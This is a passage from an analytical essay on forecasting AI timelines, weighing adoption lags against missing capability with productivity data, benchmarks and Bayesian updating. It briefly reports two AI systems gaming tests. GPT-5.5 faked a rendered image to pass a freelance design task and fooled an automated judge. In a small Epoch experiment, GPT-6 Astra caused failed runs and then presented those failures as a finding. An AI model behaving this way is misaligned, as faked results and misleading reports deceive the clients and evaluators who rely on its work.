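Revenue can understate what AI is able to do. If an AI does a $100 job for $1, it can replace the worker completely and still bring in only a hundredth of the wage. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that fierce competition tends to keep the price of AI below its value. Todd also finds that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. A 10,000-fold gap between AI revenue and the world's wage bill would close in about eight years at the 2024 rate but in about four and a half at the 2026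 rate. Growth will probably slow long before the gap closes, but the size of the gap at one moment is still a poor guide to how long it will last. Revenue growth also can't settle whether delay or missing capability explains the weak field results, since better models and wider adoption both raise revenue.

A more direct reply is that most people with short timelines expect human-like AI soon but do not claim that it exists already. They think today's models are useful but unreliable. Delay can reasonably explain weak results from such a tool, because a firm has to learn which tasks it can hand over and how to catch the mistakes. The comparison with skilled immigrants does not fit this case, because immigrants take jobs that employers designed for people. Current AI does some parts of a job very well and others badly, so the employer has to redesign the job.

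Sometimes the obstacle is a missing product. A coding agent such as Claude Code combines a model with software that lets it open files, run programs and correct its own errors. Building that software took a lot of engineering. Someone who tried the same model only in a chat window might have concluded that it was little use to programmers. In occupations where nobody has built the equivalent, a model may already have abilities that no employer can use. An outsider could call this either delay or missing capability, and the practical difference is how long the remaining engineering takes.

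### Patel's change of mind

By November 2026, Patel's timeline was much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

Mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions, but replies that AI solved the problem without that ability. AI research may need the ability even less, because an AI company mainly wants a training method that works and can test one by running it, whereas mathematicians want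 to understand why something is true.

Patel also cited signs that AI was already speeding up AI research. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by AI use were using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August.

Patel still did not think slow diffusion was the right explanation. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published less than two weeks later, described current AI as worse than humans at almost everything. GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but could not do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel had, however, changed position on how AI might acquire the missing abilities. In December 2025, Patel had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to give AI that ability. A year later, Patel expected automated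 research to produce as much progress in one year as had separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

Missing capability does not imply a long wait. A forecaster can believe that AI does little at work because it can't yet do the work, and also that it will be able to within a few years. In that case, weak field results accurately reflect what AI can do now but are little help in estimating how fast it is improving.

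Other well-informed people are less sure of this route. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the economist Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an explosion of self-improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on the other side of the debate, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

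### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to transform the economy over decades, mostly for reasons that would slow down even a very capable AI. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, their paper *AI as Normal Technology* argues that researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each step depends on the one before, but the early steps also depend on lessons from the later ones.

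The paper compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a chess program. AlphaZero surpassed every human player after a few hours of training because it could learn by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have needed two decades of development, much of it in careful road trials, because a simulator cannot reproduce everything that happens on a street. Medicine is similar. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

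Narayanan and Kapoor also think usage figures overstate adoption. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Their argument implies that slow diffusion causes missing capability. If an AI can learn to handle sepsis or city traffic only from use in hospitals and on roads, cautious adoption also slows its learning. A forecaster who agrees cannot dismiss a low adoption figure because the AI is supposedly improving anyway.

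How far this applies depends on the kind of work. A computer can check a proof without real-world feedback, and models have improved at mathematics very quickly, as AlphaZero did at chess. AI research may be similar, if Patel is right about it. But people find out by trying whether a treatment works, or whether a new way of handling complaints keeps a firm's customers. Second Thoughts adds that people with short timelines might expect an AI that becomes excellent at coding to develop general skills that transfer to such work with little further feedback. Nobody has settled whether that would happen, and the question matters more to the dispute than how quickly office workers sign up for subscriptions.

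### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones gives another reason to expect modest effects, even from very capable AI. A process with many necessary steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows, an idea known as the weak-link or O-ring theory. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's paper, summarises the argument. For example, a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year.

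In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. A standard formula gives the same number. Let $s$ be the share of inputs that becomes free and unlimited, and let $\sigma$ be the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Output is then multiplied by:

$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $s$ at one half and $\sigma$ at 0.2, this is 1.19. The elasticity of 0.2 is close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production. The table shows how much the result depends on the elasticity.

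| Share of inputs that becomes free | Gain in output if $\sigma$ is 0.2 | Gain in output if $\sigma$ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, roughly software's share of the US economy | 0.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 19% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 900% |
| 99% | 216% | 9,900% |

These gains are calculated with every other input held fixed. Displaced office workers could move into the remaining jobs, which would raise output further. The weak links may also change. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable's score on a simulated robotics test rose from 27.6% in version 5.1 to 64.9% in version 5.2.

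Even so, the calculation is a reason not to read too much into national productivity figures. If firms took 20 years to replace all cognitive labour and GDP rose by 19% as a result, annual growth would be only about 0.9 percentage points higher, so one year of unimpressive national figures would be compatible with an AI that could do every office job.

Weak links also explain how a small missing capability can cancel a large gain. If an AI can do nine of the ten steps in a job but fails at the tenth, the employer still needs someone who understands the whole job. Missing capability therefore looks like delay from outside, because the AI improves for years with little effect, and the effect comes quickly once it can do the last step.

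### AI compared with electric motors

Electrification is the usual precedent for a long delay, but several of its causes are weaker for AI.

Factory owners kept their shafts and belts because a new electric plant required a new building. An office can rent AI by the month and run it on the computers it already owns, while AI and cloud companies pay for the data centres. The office's past investment is in its software, records and routines. These can be a serious obstacle, and the software company that He and colleagues studied gained much less from AI in its older code. But an office can replace its routines without waiting for a building to wear out.

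A manufacturer who bought a motor in 1900 had to buy another one to benefit from ten years of better engineering, whereas a firm that uses AI over the internet can switch to a better model the day it appears. The new model can also cost less. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less than its predecessor for the same amount of text. The ease of upgrading is probably the biggest reason to expect a shorter diffusion lag, though it also means that staff may have to relearn what the AI can do several times a year.

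AI takes less skill to start using than unit drive did, since anyone can give it instructions in ordinary language, whereas unit drive needed engineers who could redesign a factory. But an AI's failures can be harder to notice than a stopped motor, because a wrong answer can look right. Even people who use AI every day find its mistakes hard to predict, so they need longer to learn when to trust it than how to use it.

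There is little reason to expect regulation to slow AI less than it slowed electricity, and in some fields it may slow AI more. Hospitals, courts and banks face licensing rules and legal liability that better software cannot remove. Second Thoughts suggests that firms or countries willing to move faster might outcompete cautious ones, as Uber did by ignoring taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety concerns will and should limit the pace of adoption.

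The clearest difference between AI and earlier technologies such as the electric motor is that AI can do some of the reorganising. It can write down undocumented procedures, convert old records and answer new employees' questions, and automated reviewers already check much of the code at the company He and colleagues studied. The more capable AI becomes, the shorter its diffusion lag should be. A long delay would then be some evidence of missing capability, a milder version of Patel's argument.

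AI can only do part of the reorganising, though. It could plan a railway quickly, for example, but the country would still have to build it. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and fellow economist Tamay Besiroglu compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived as well as more horsepower. They expect AI to require similarly broad changes.

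### Freelance projects

A client who hires a freelancer sends a brief and some files and gets finished work back. The client has nothing to reorganise, so if an AI can't do such a project, the J-curve can't explain the failure.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI succeeds at this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. *AI打工大排行* (Xinzhiyuan, 2026) reports that the projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis, and took a professional a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

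When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The score had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October 2025, AI succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, and delay could not have been the reason. Patel was largely right about this kind of work that December. But the score has since risen more than sixteenfold on the same projects, without any client having to reorganise. It would have been badly wrong to infer from the 2.5% score that useful automation of such work was decades away.

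Better models account for only part of the increase. By mid-2026 the testers were also giving the AI more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. They found that the critic improved results but did not measure by how much. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from poor tools rather than from the model, as with programmers who had only a chat window. A client in 2025 would have had to build those tools, a small example of the hidden preparation that the J-curve describes.

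The failures that remained in mid-2026 look like missing capability. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to fake a good picture of the room. The testers had built an automated judge to save money, but it would have had to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to notice the fake. The automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%.

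Success on the index did not depend on how long a project took a person. AI finished some work in minutes that takes people hours, such as digital art, but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. METR's task lengths are therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do this work. An AI that succeeds half the time on software tasks that take people 27 hours may still be unable to transcribe a short song.

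A freelance project is also easier than a job in that the brief and files contain most of what the AI needs, while an employee has to know what the boss disliked last time. Epoch AI tested this harder kind of work by giving six models 11 tasks from its own office, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its staff but still failed, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding. In a November retest that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none of the six models met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good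 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

Epoch's staff study AI for a living, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain these failures. They had also dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If capability were the main obstacle, we would expect organisations to make almost no use of AI for a task until it was good enough, then adopt it rapidly. Epoch's chart-making fits that pattern, though it is only one task at one organisation.

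The freelance market will soon offer a larger test. If clients can get acceptable work from AI on two projects in five, and delay is unimportant, spending on such projects should fall quickly or clients should order many more of them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. It came out on November 10, 2026, the day after Anthropic published the 41.3% result, so it can't show how clients responded to the newest models. Some delay is likely even here, because a client who can't tell good results from bad ones has to inspect all five and may prefer to pay one reliable person.

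### New firms

Companies founded in 2025 have no old procedures to replace, so if old habits are the main obstacle to productivity gains from AI, these companies should produce far more per worker than established competitors. If AI instead lacks necessary abilities, they will need about as many workers as those competitors to produce the same output.

Two findings hint at delay. Younger American manufacturers suffered less when they adopted AI, and developers at He and colleagues' company gained more in newer code, though the second finding could also reflect a limit of the AI. Neither study compared output per worker in firms designed around AI with output per worker in similar firms that were not. The app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined give less support to delay, because the extra apps did not raise total use.

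High sales per worker at a small company can be misleading evidence of productivity, because sales include the value of what the company buys from others. Suppose a start-up has ten employees and sales of $10 million, and pays an AI company $6 million to use its models. Its sales per worker are $1 million, but it has added only $4 million of value, or $400,000 per worker. An established competitor with 25 employees, sales of $12 million and $2 million of outside costs has sales of only $480,000 per worker, but also adds $400,000 of value per worker. The start-up's sales per worker are higher because it pays a supplier for AI instead of paying wages to more staff. People also hear mostly about the start-ups that succeeded, so a fair test would follow every firm founded in a given year, including those that closed, and count the value each one added.

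Even very productive new firms would take years to affect national figures. If they employed 2% of workers and each worker produced twice as much as the average, national output per worker would be only 2% higher. A boom among start-ups could therefore be clear evidence of AI's ability years before it mattered to the economy.

### AI developers

The companies that build AI know the tools better than anyone and face few restrictions on using them internally. If AI still does not speed up their work, unfamiliarity cannot be the reason.

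Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*). By the company's own measure, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but none of the work counted as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work*).

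The effect on research was much smaller than the increase in code. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

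METR tentatively judges that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though outsiders cannot fully check this because of Anthropic's redactions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to stop it continuing over the next year.

Weak links are a natural explanation for the gap between 45 times as much code and twice the progress. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding instant, the researcher can do at most twice as much research, however much code the AI produces. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's code, though others at METR disagree.

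Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt (2026) reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

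Slow adoption is a poor explanation for DeepMind's result, because its engineers were using AI. Either writing code was not what limited its research, or AI still needed too much human help to speed up the rest of the work. The 88% figure is evidence of missing capability if people had to step in to keep the AI from going wrong, but some of it may reflect company rules about who must approve a change.

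The two companies may also differ less than they seem to, because they use different indices. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right, Anthropic's pace has risen by 40% rather than doubled. DeepMind may also be slower to reorganise because it is part of a much larger company. Its position may have changed since October. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its new head, said in November that its models were improving themselves (Morris, 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*). An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the next reading of DeepMind's index should show whether he was right.

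If METR's central estimate is correct, Anthropic's experience suggests that expert users can turn a capable AI into faster work within about a year. Few hospitals or accounting firms will move that fast, but the example makes a delay of decades hard to defend where the AI is already good enough and users are free to reorganise their work. At both companies, people still had to supply much of the direction, even though nobody there needed persuading to use AI.

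## How far a forecaster should discount weak field results

People arguing about AI timelines may mean any of three dates. The first is when an AI will first be able to do some hard kind of work, such as almost any office job. The second is when AI will take over most of the research that improves AI. The third is when AI will have a large effect on the economy, such as doubling its growth rate. A lag between what AI can do and what it does at work affects each date differently.

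### What a lag does to each forecast

Slow adoption weakens field evidence about when an AI capability will arrive. Suppose an AI able to do almost any office job will exist in 2030, and firms will then need six years to put it to wide use. Productivity figures for 2031 could look ordinary even though the AI had already existed for a year. Figures for 2026 are also weak evidence about the 2030 date, because slow adoption hides the effects of today's less capable AI too.

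The same six-year lag pushes the economic effect back to 2036, or to 2042 if firms need 12 years. A longer lag makes weak figures easier to excuse, but it also delays the boom. A forecaster who dismisses today's figures because factories took 40 years to electrify can't also predict double-digit growth soon after the capability arrives.

The automation of AI research depends mainly on how a few companies use their own models, and their staff adopt new ones quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that progress could accelerate inside AI laboratories before it had much economic effect, and that outsiders might see little of it. Slow adoption elsewhere could still matter somewhat, since weak sales would leave AI companies less money for chips. But national productivity is close to useless for forecasting when AI research might be automated.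 The pace of research at the AI companies is better evidence, though METR's estimate for Anthropic and Google DeepMind's finding about itself support different conclusions.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated AI's capabilities from its economic effects when they surveyed economists, AI specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey reports that economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, with AI completing coding tasks that take a person five days, and another 14% to "rapid" progress, with AI outperforming people at most kinds of work. Yet the median respondent expected GDP to grow by only 2.5% a year. The experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because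 they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A forecast of modest growth is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster expects weak AI.

### A sceptic and a reply

Yarrow (2025), in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, treats AI's weak effect on productivity as evidence about capability. Yarrow lists "little if any clear, observable effect of AI on economic productivity" among more than a dozen reasons for doubting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is near. The list also describes AI progress as slow and incremental, which is hard to maintain after a year in which AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, but the productivity point doesn't depend on that claim.

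Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, relies on other evidence, chiefly that AI can complete increasingly long tasks and that customers are paying more and more for it. Schubert writes, "Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically," and adds that it is hardly cautious to assume that people who use AI every day are wrong about its value.

Yarrow replied that a narrow AI can earn a lot of money, and that nobody should extrapolate a trend without explaining its cause. This is a fair objection to using revenue alone. But weak productivity also needs a causal explanation before anyone can treat it as a sign of what AI can't do, and a diffusion lag is one possible explanation. Neither writer estimated how likely weak productivity would be if powerful AI were close, and the weight of the evidence depends on that probability.

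### How much should weak productivity change a forecast?

A forecaster might start with even odds on two views. The short view is that AI able to do almost any office job will exist by 2032, and the long view is that it will take longer. The forecaster then learns that national productivity figures show no clear effect of AI.

If there were no lags, weak productivity would be fairly surprising on the short view. Suppose its probability is 0.2 on the short view and 0.8 on the long one. In 100 possible worlds, 50 of each kind, productivity would be weak in 10 of the short worlds and 40 of the long ones. The short view is correct in 10 of those 50 worlds, so the forecaster should lower the probability of the short view from 50% to 20%.

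Lags make weak productivity more likely under both short and long timelines, but the increase is larger under short timelines because there are larger gains to delay. If lags raise the probability of weak productivity to 0.7 under short timelines and 0.9 under long ones, then out of 50 cases of each, productivity is weak in 35 with short timelines and 45 with long ones. The probability of short timelines given weak productivity is then 35 in 80, or about 44%.

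The general formula is Bayes' rule. If $p$ is the starting probability of the short view, and weak productivity has probability $q_S$ on the short view and $q_L$ on the long one, the new probability of the short view is:

$$\frac{p\,q_S}{p\,q_S + (1-p)\,q_L}$$

In the example, allowing for lags raises the forecaster's probability of short timelines from 20% most of the way back to the initial 50%. It can't raise the probability above 50% unless weak productivity is more likely on the short view than on the long one. If lags were so long that productivity would be weak on either view, the probability would be exactly 50%. Discounting weak field results removes a reason to believe in long timelines, but evidence for short ones has to come from elsewhere, such as METR's measurements of task length or AI's recent results in mathematics.

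Weak productivity could be more likely on the short view than on the long view if firms prepare hardest for a powerful technology, because preparation lowers measured productivity. If its probability were 0.9 on the short view and 0.8 on the long view, the probability of the short view would rise only from 50% to 53%. A forecaster would need direct records of a surge in preparation to use this argument. Even a surge would show only that firms expect AI to be useful, and productivity dips whether or not a reorganisation succeeds.

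The table below shows how the result varies with the probabilities and with the forecaster's starting point.

| Probability of weak productivity on the short view | On the long view | Short view if it started at 20% | If it started at 50% | If it started at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 13% | 37% | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 16% | 44% | 76% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

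The second row describes a forecaster who isn't sure that lags are the explanation. This forecaster gives 60% weight to the probabilities with lags and 40% to those without, so the probability of weak productivity on the short view is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Most forecasters should probably be near this row, because the evidence from firms supports both delay and missing capability.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times. If few people use AI, national productivity, company profits, executives' surveys and two other measures will all be weak for the same reason, and the fifth will add very little to the first. If a forecaster treated the five as independent, and each weak result had a probability of 0.7 under the short view and 0.9 otherwise, together they would wrongly lower the probability of the short view from 50% to 22%. The same caution applies to evidence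 for short timelines, since better models raise both benchmark scores and revenue.

Lags also mean that strong productivity results should shift a forecast more than weak ones. If weak productivity has a probability of 0.7 under short timelines and 0.9 under long ones, strong productivity has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and seeing it would raise the probability of short timelines from 50% to 75%. In practice the increase should be smaller, because a productivity boom can have causes other than AI, and could also come from firms quickly adopting AI that had improved only modestly.

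### Which results deserve the largest discount?

The probabilities should differ from one field measure to another, because each kind of delay affects some measures more than others.

| Field measure | Discount for mismeasurement | Discount for adjustment cost | Discount for slow adoption | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National TFP | Large | Moderate | Large | Statisticians leave out most training and include firms that barely use AI |
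| Sales and profits of firms that adopt AI | Large | Large | Moderate | Accountants treat training as a cost, routines may break down, and many staff may not use the AI |
| Trials inside firms | Small | Moderate | Small | Researchers know who has the tool, but users may still be learning |
| Speed of research at AI developers | Small | Small | Small | Staff know the tools well and are keen to use them |
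| Self-contained paid tasks | None | Very small | None | The client has nothing to reorganise, though somebody must give the AI suitable software |

A forecaster could reasonably use probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 for national TFP, or a pair closer together. For paid tasks, 0.2 and 0.8 may need no adjustment. Trials fall in between, and a short trial with beginners deserves a larger discount than a long one with experienced users.

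A forecaster can't simply add the discounts for slow adoption and mismeasurement, because the two explanations partly conflict. The J-curve explanation assumes that firms do a great deal of uncounted work to prepare for AI. If only one accountant in 20 uses the system, there isn't much training to leave out of the figures. A forecaster who blames weak productivity on low use therefore can't also assume that half the workforce is retraining.

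Even a result that needs no discount may not tell a forecaster much about AI timelines. AI's success rate on freelance projects rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, so a forecaster learns more from how fast it is rising than from its level.

### What should productivity look like if AI advances quickly?

To choose the probabilities sensibly, a forecaster has to know how much productivity growth each view predicts and when. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to work this out. It comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, though it attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Charles Jones, a co-author, also made the weak-link argument for modest effects.

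In their model, AI's contribution to TFP is approximately:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Here $s_L$ is labour's share of income, which they set at 60%. $m$ is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, $d$ is the share of that work people do with AI, and $a$ is the productivity gain when AI is used, measured in logarithms. In their "substantial" scenario for 2030, the overall gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

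| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Measured TFP growth over the previous year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

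All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14% of tasks and people used it for about 10% of that work, or about 1.4% of all work in the economy. Even if AI made the work it was used for 50% more productive, TFP would rise by only about a third of one per cent in total, spread over several years. National figures would therefore look unremarkable at the start of both the modest and the extreme scenarios.

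Korinek and colleagues publish detailed growth rates only for 2030, but their equations and inputs give approximate figures for earlier years. The table shows how many percentage points AI adds to annual TFP growth, which would otherwise be 1%.

| Year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2027 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2028 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 2029 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 6.3 |

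In 2026 the modest and extreme scenarios differ by less than half a point, which is smaller than some recent revisions to official productivity figures. Weak national productivity this year should therefore hardly change anyone's timeline, and even probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 may exaggerate its importance. By 2028 the difference is nearly four points, which is too large to be obscured by ordinary revisions.

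Many published forecasts are closer to the modest scenario. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the scenarios with two forecasts from 2024 that use much the same formula. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add 0.07 points a year to TFP growth over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.68. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of the economy and that 23% of that work could be automated profitably. Aghion and Bunel assumed 60% and 50%. An effect of 0.07 points is too small to detect in national data, so weak figures fit both Acemoglu's forecast and one in which AI adds nothing.

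### How much of this could mismeasurement hide?

The model includes ordinary capital but no hidden investment, so a J-curve would lower measured growth below these figures. If each dollar of AI investment came with one or two dollars of hidden investment, and AI investment grew by 30% a year, official statistics would miss roughly a quarter to half a point of annual growth. That could hide everything AI adds to growth in the modest scenario. In the substantial scenario, it could hide most or all of what AI adds in 2027, but more than half would be visible by 2029.

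The productivity gain in the extreme scenario is much too large to go unmeasured. TFP rises by 13.4% by 2030, with almost all of the gain coming after mid-2026. The largest estimated understatement of American TFP, 15.9%, is similar in size but built up over more than 50 years. Firms would presumably prepare for AI much more intensively in this scenario, but to keep the whole gain out of the statistics, uncounted preparation would have to make up about 12% of the country's output, equivalent to one worker in eight doing nothing else.

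Slow adoption can hide far more of AI's abilities than mismeasurement can. The formula multiplies what AI can affect by how much people use it, so the TFP figure alone can't separate the two. Suppose economists find in 2029 that AI has raised TFP by 1% in total and makes work 35% more productive wherever people use it. If people use AI for 40% of the work it can affect, then it can affect only about 14% of the economy's tasks, no more than in mid-2026. If they use it for 10% of that work, it can affect about 56% of tasks, more than in the extreme scenario. A forecaster therefore needs good data on use to infer AI's abilities from productivity.

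Such data are also hard to interpret. The 14% estimate for mid-2026 comes from the tasks for which people already use Claude at work, so it treats tasks that AI could do but nobody has tried as beyond AI's reach. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues start from gains of 35% to 57% per task, based on trials and leading firms, but an estimate from conversations with Claude implies that people finish tasks about five times as fast. Some of that gap may close as people learn to use AI better, but part of it may never close, for example if the Claude-based estimate leaves out time people later spend checking the work.

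Economists also disagree about whether powerful AI would produce fast growth. In the "rapid" scenario of the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030, but the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. In the extreme scenario, AI is less capable, doing about half of today's cognitive work and bringing no rapid advance in robotics, yet GDP grows by 15.4%. Adoption must explain part of the difference, since the extreme scenario assumes that people will soon use AI for most of the work it can affect. The surveyed economists cited the decades that passed before electrification, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Schubert suspects that many respondents did not fully grasp how capable the AI in the rapid scenario would be.

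This disagreement affects how a forecaster should react to a weak productivity figure for 2028. Someone who agrees with the surveyed economists might put the probability of such a figure at 0.8 if timelines are short and 0.95 if they are long. Seeing it would lower their confidence in short timelines from 50% to 46%. Someone who expects short timelines to look like the extreme scenario might use 0.1 and 0.95 instead, and their confidence would fall from 50% to about 10%. A supporter of short timelines who has been predicting an economic explosion before 2030 should accept the larger reduction.

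### When should the discount shrink?

A lag is a claim about delay, so it becomes a worse excuse as the reasons for the delay disappear. Several observations would be good grounds for reducing the discount:

- People come to use AI for a much larger share of the work it can affect, say 40% instead of 10%, and productivity still doesn't improve. Low use would then explain much less of the weakness.
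- Firms stop increasing the hours they spend on AI training and redesign, but measured growth still hasn't picked up after five to seven years, the period over which returns on computers were largest.
- Firms founded around AI, with no old routines to replace, add no more value per worker than older competitors.
- Staff who have used AI daily for two years gain no more from it than beginners do. If adjustment were the main problem, practice should help.
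- Non-users increasingly tell surveys that they tried AI and gave up because of its mistakes.
- AI takes over much of the work of reorganising firms, which should shorten the delay.

The relevant evidence on the automation of AI research is whether AI companies improve their models faster as they use more AI. If the pace of improvement stayed the same for another two years, a lag would be a poor explanation, though a shortage of chips for experiments might explain it.

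Some of this evidence should arrive soon. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects to see "in the next year or two" how fast AI improves, how fast it spreads and how much it raises productivity. Unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signs, and the scenarios diverge much more sharply towards 2030.

A forecaster can guard against making the same excuse every year by writing down in advance how likely weak results would be under each view. For example, the forecaster might give weak national productivity a probability of 0.85 in 2026, 0.5 in 2028 and 0.25 in 2030 if the short view is right, and 0.9 in all three years if the long view is right. A forecaster who started from even odds each time and then saw a weak figure would give the short view a probability of 49% in 2026, 36% in 2028 and 22% in 2030. These numbers assume that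 use of AI grows quickly. If surveys in 2028 found that people still used AI for only a tenth of the work it could affect, the forecaster would have good reason to stay closer to 49%, and should also push back the date of any predicted economic boom.
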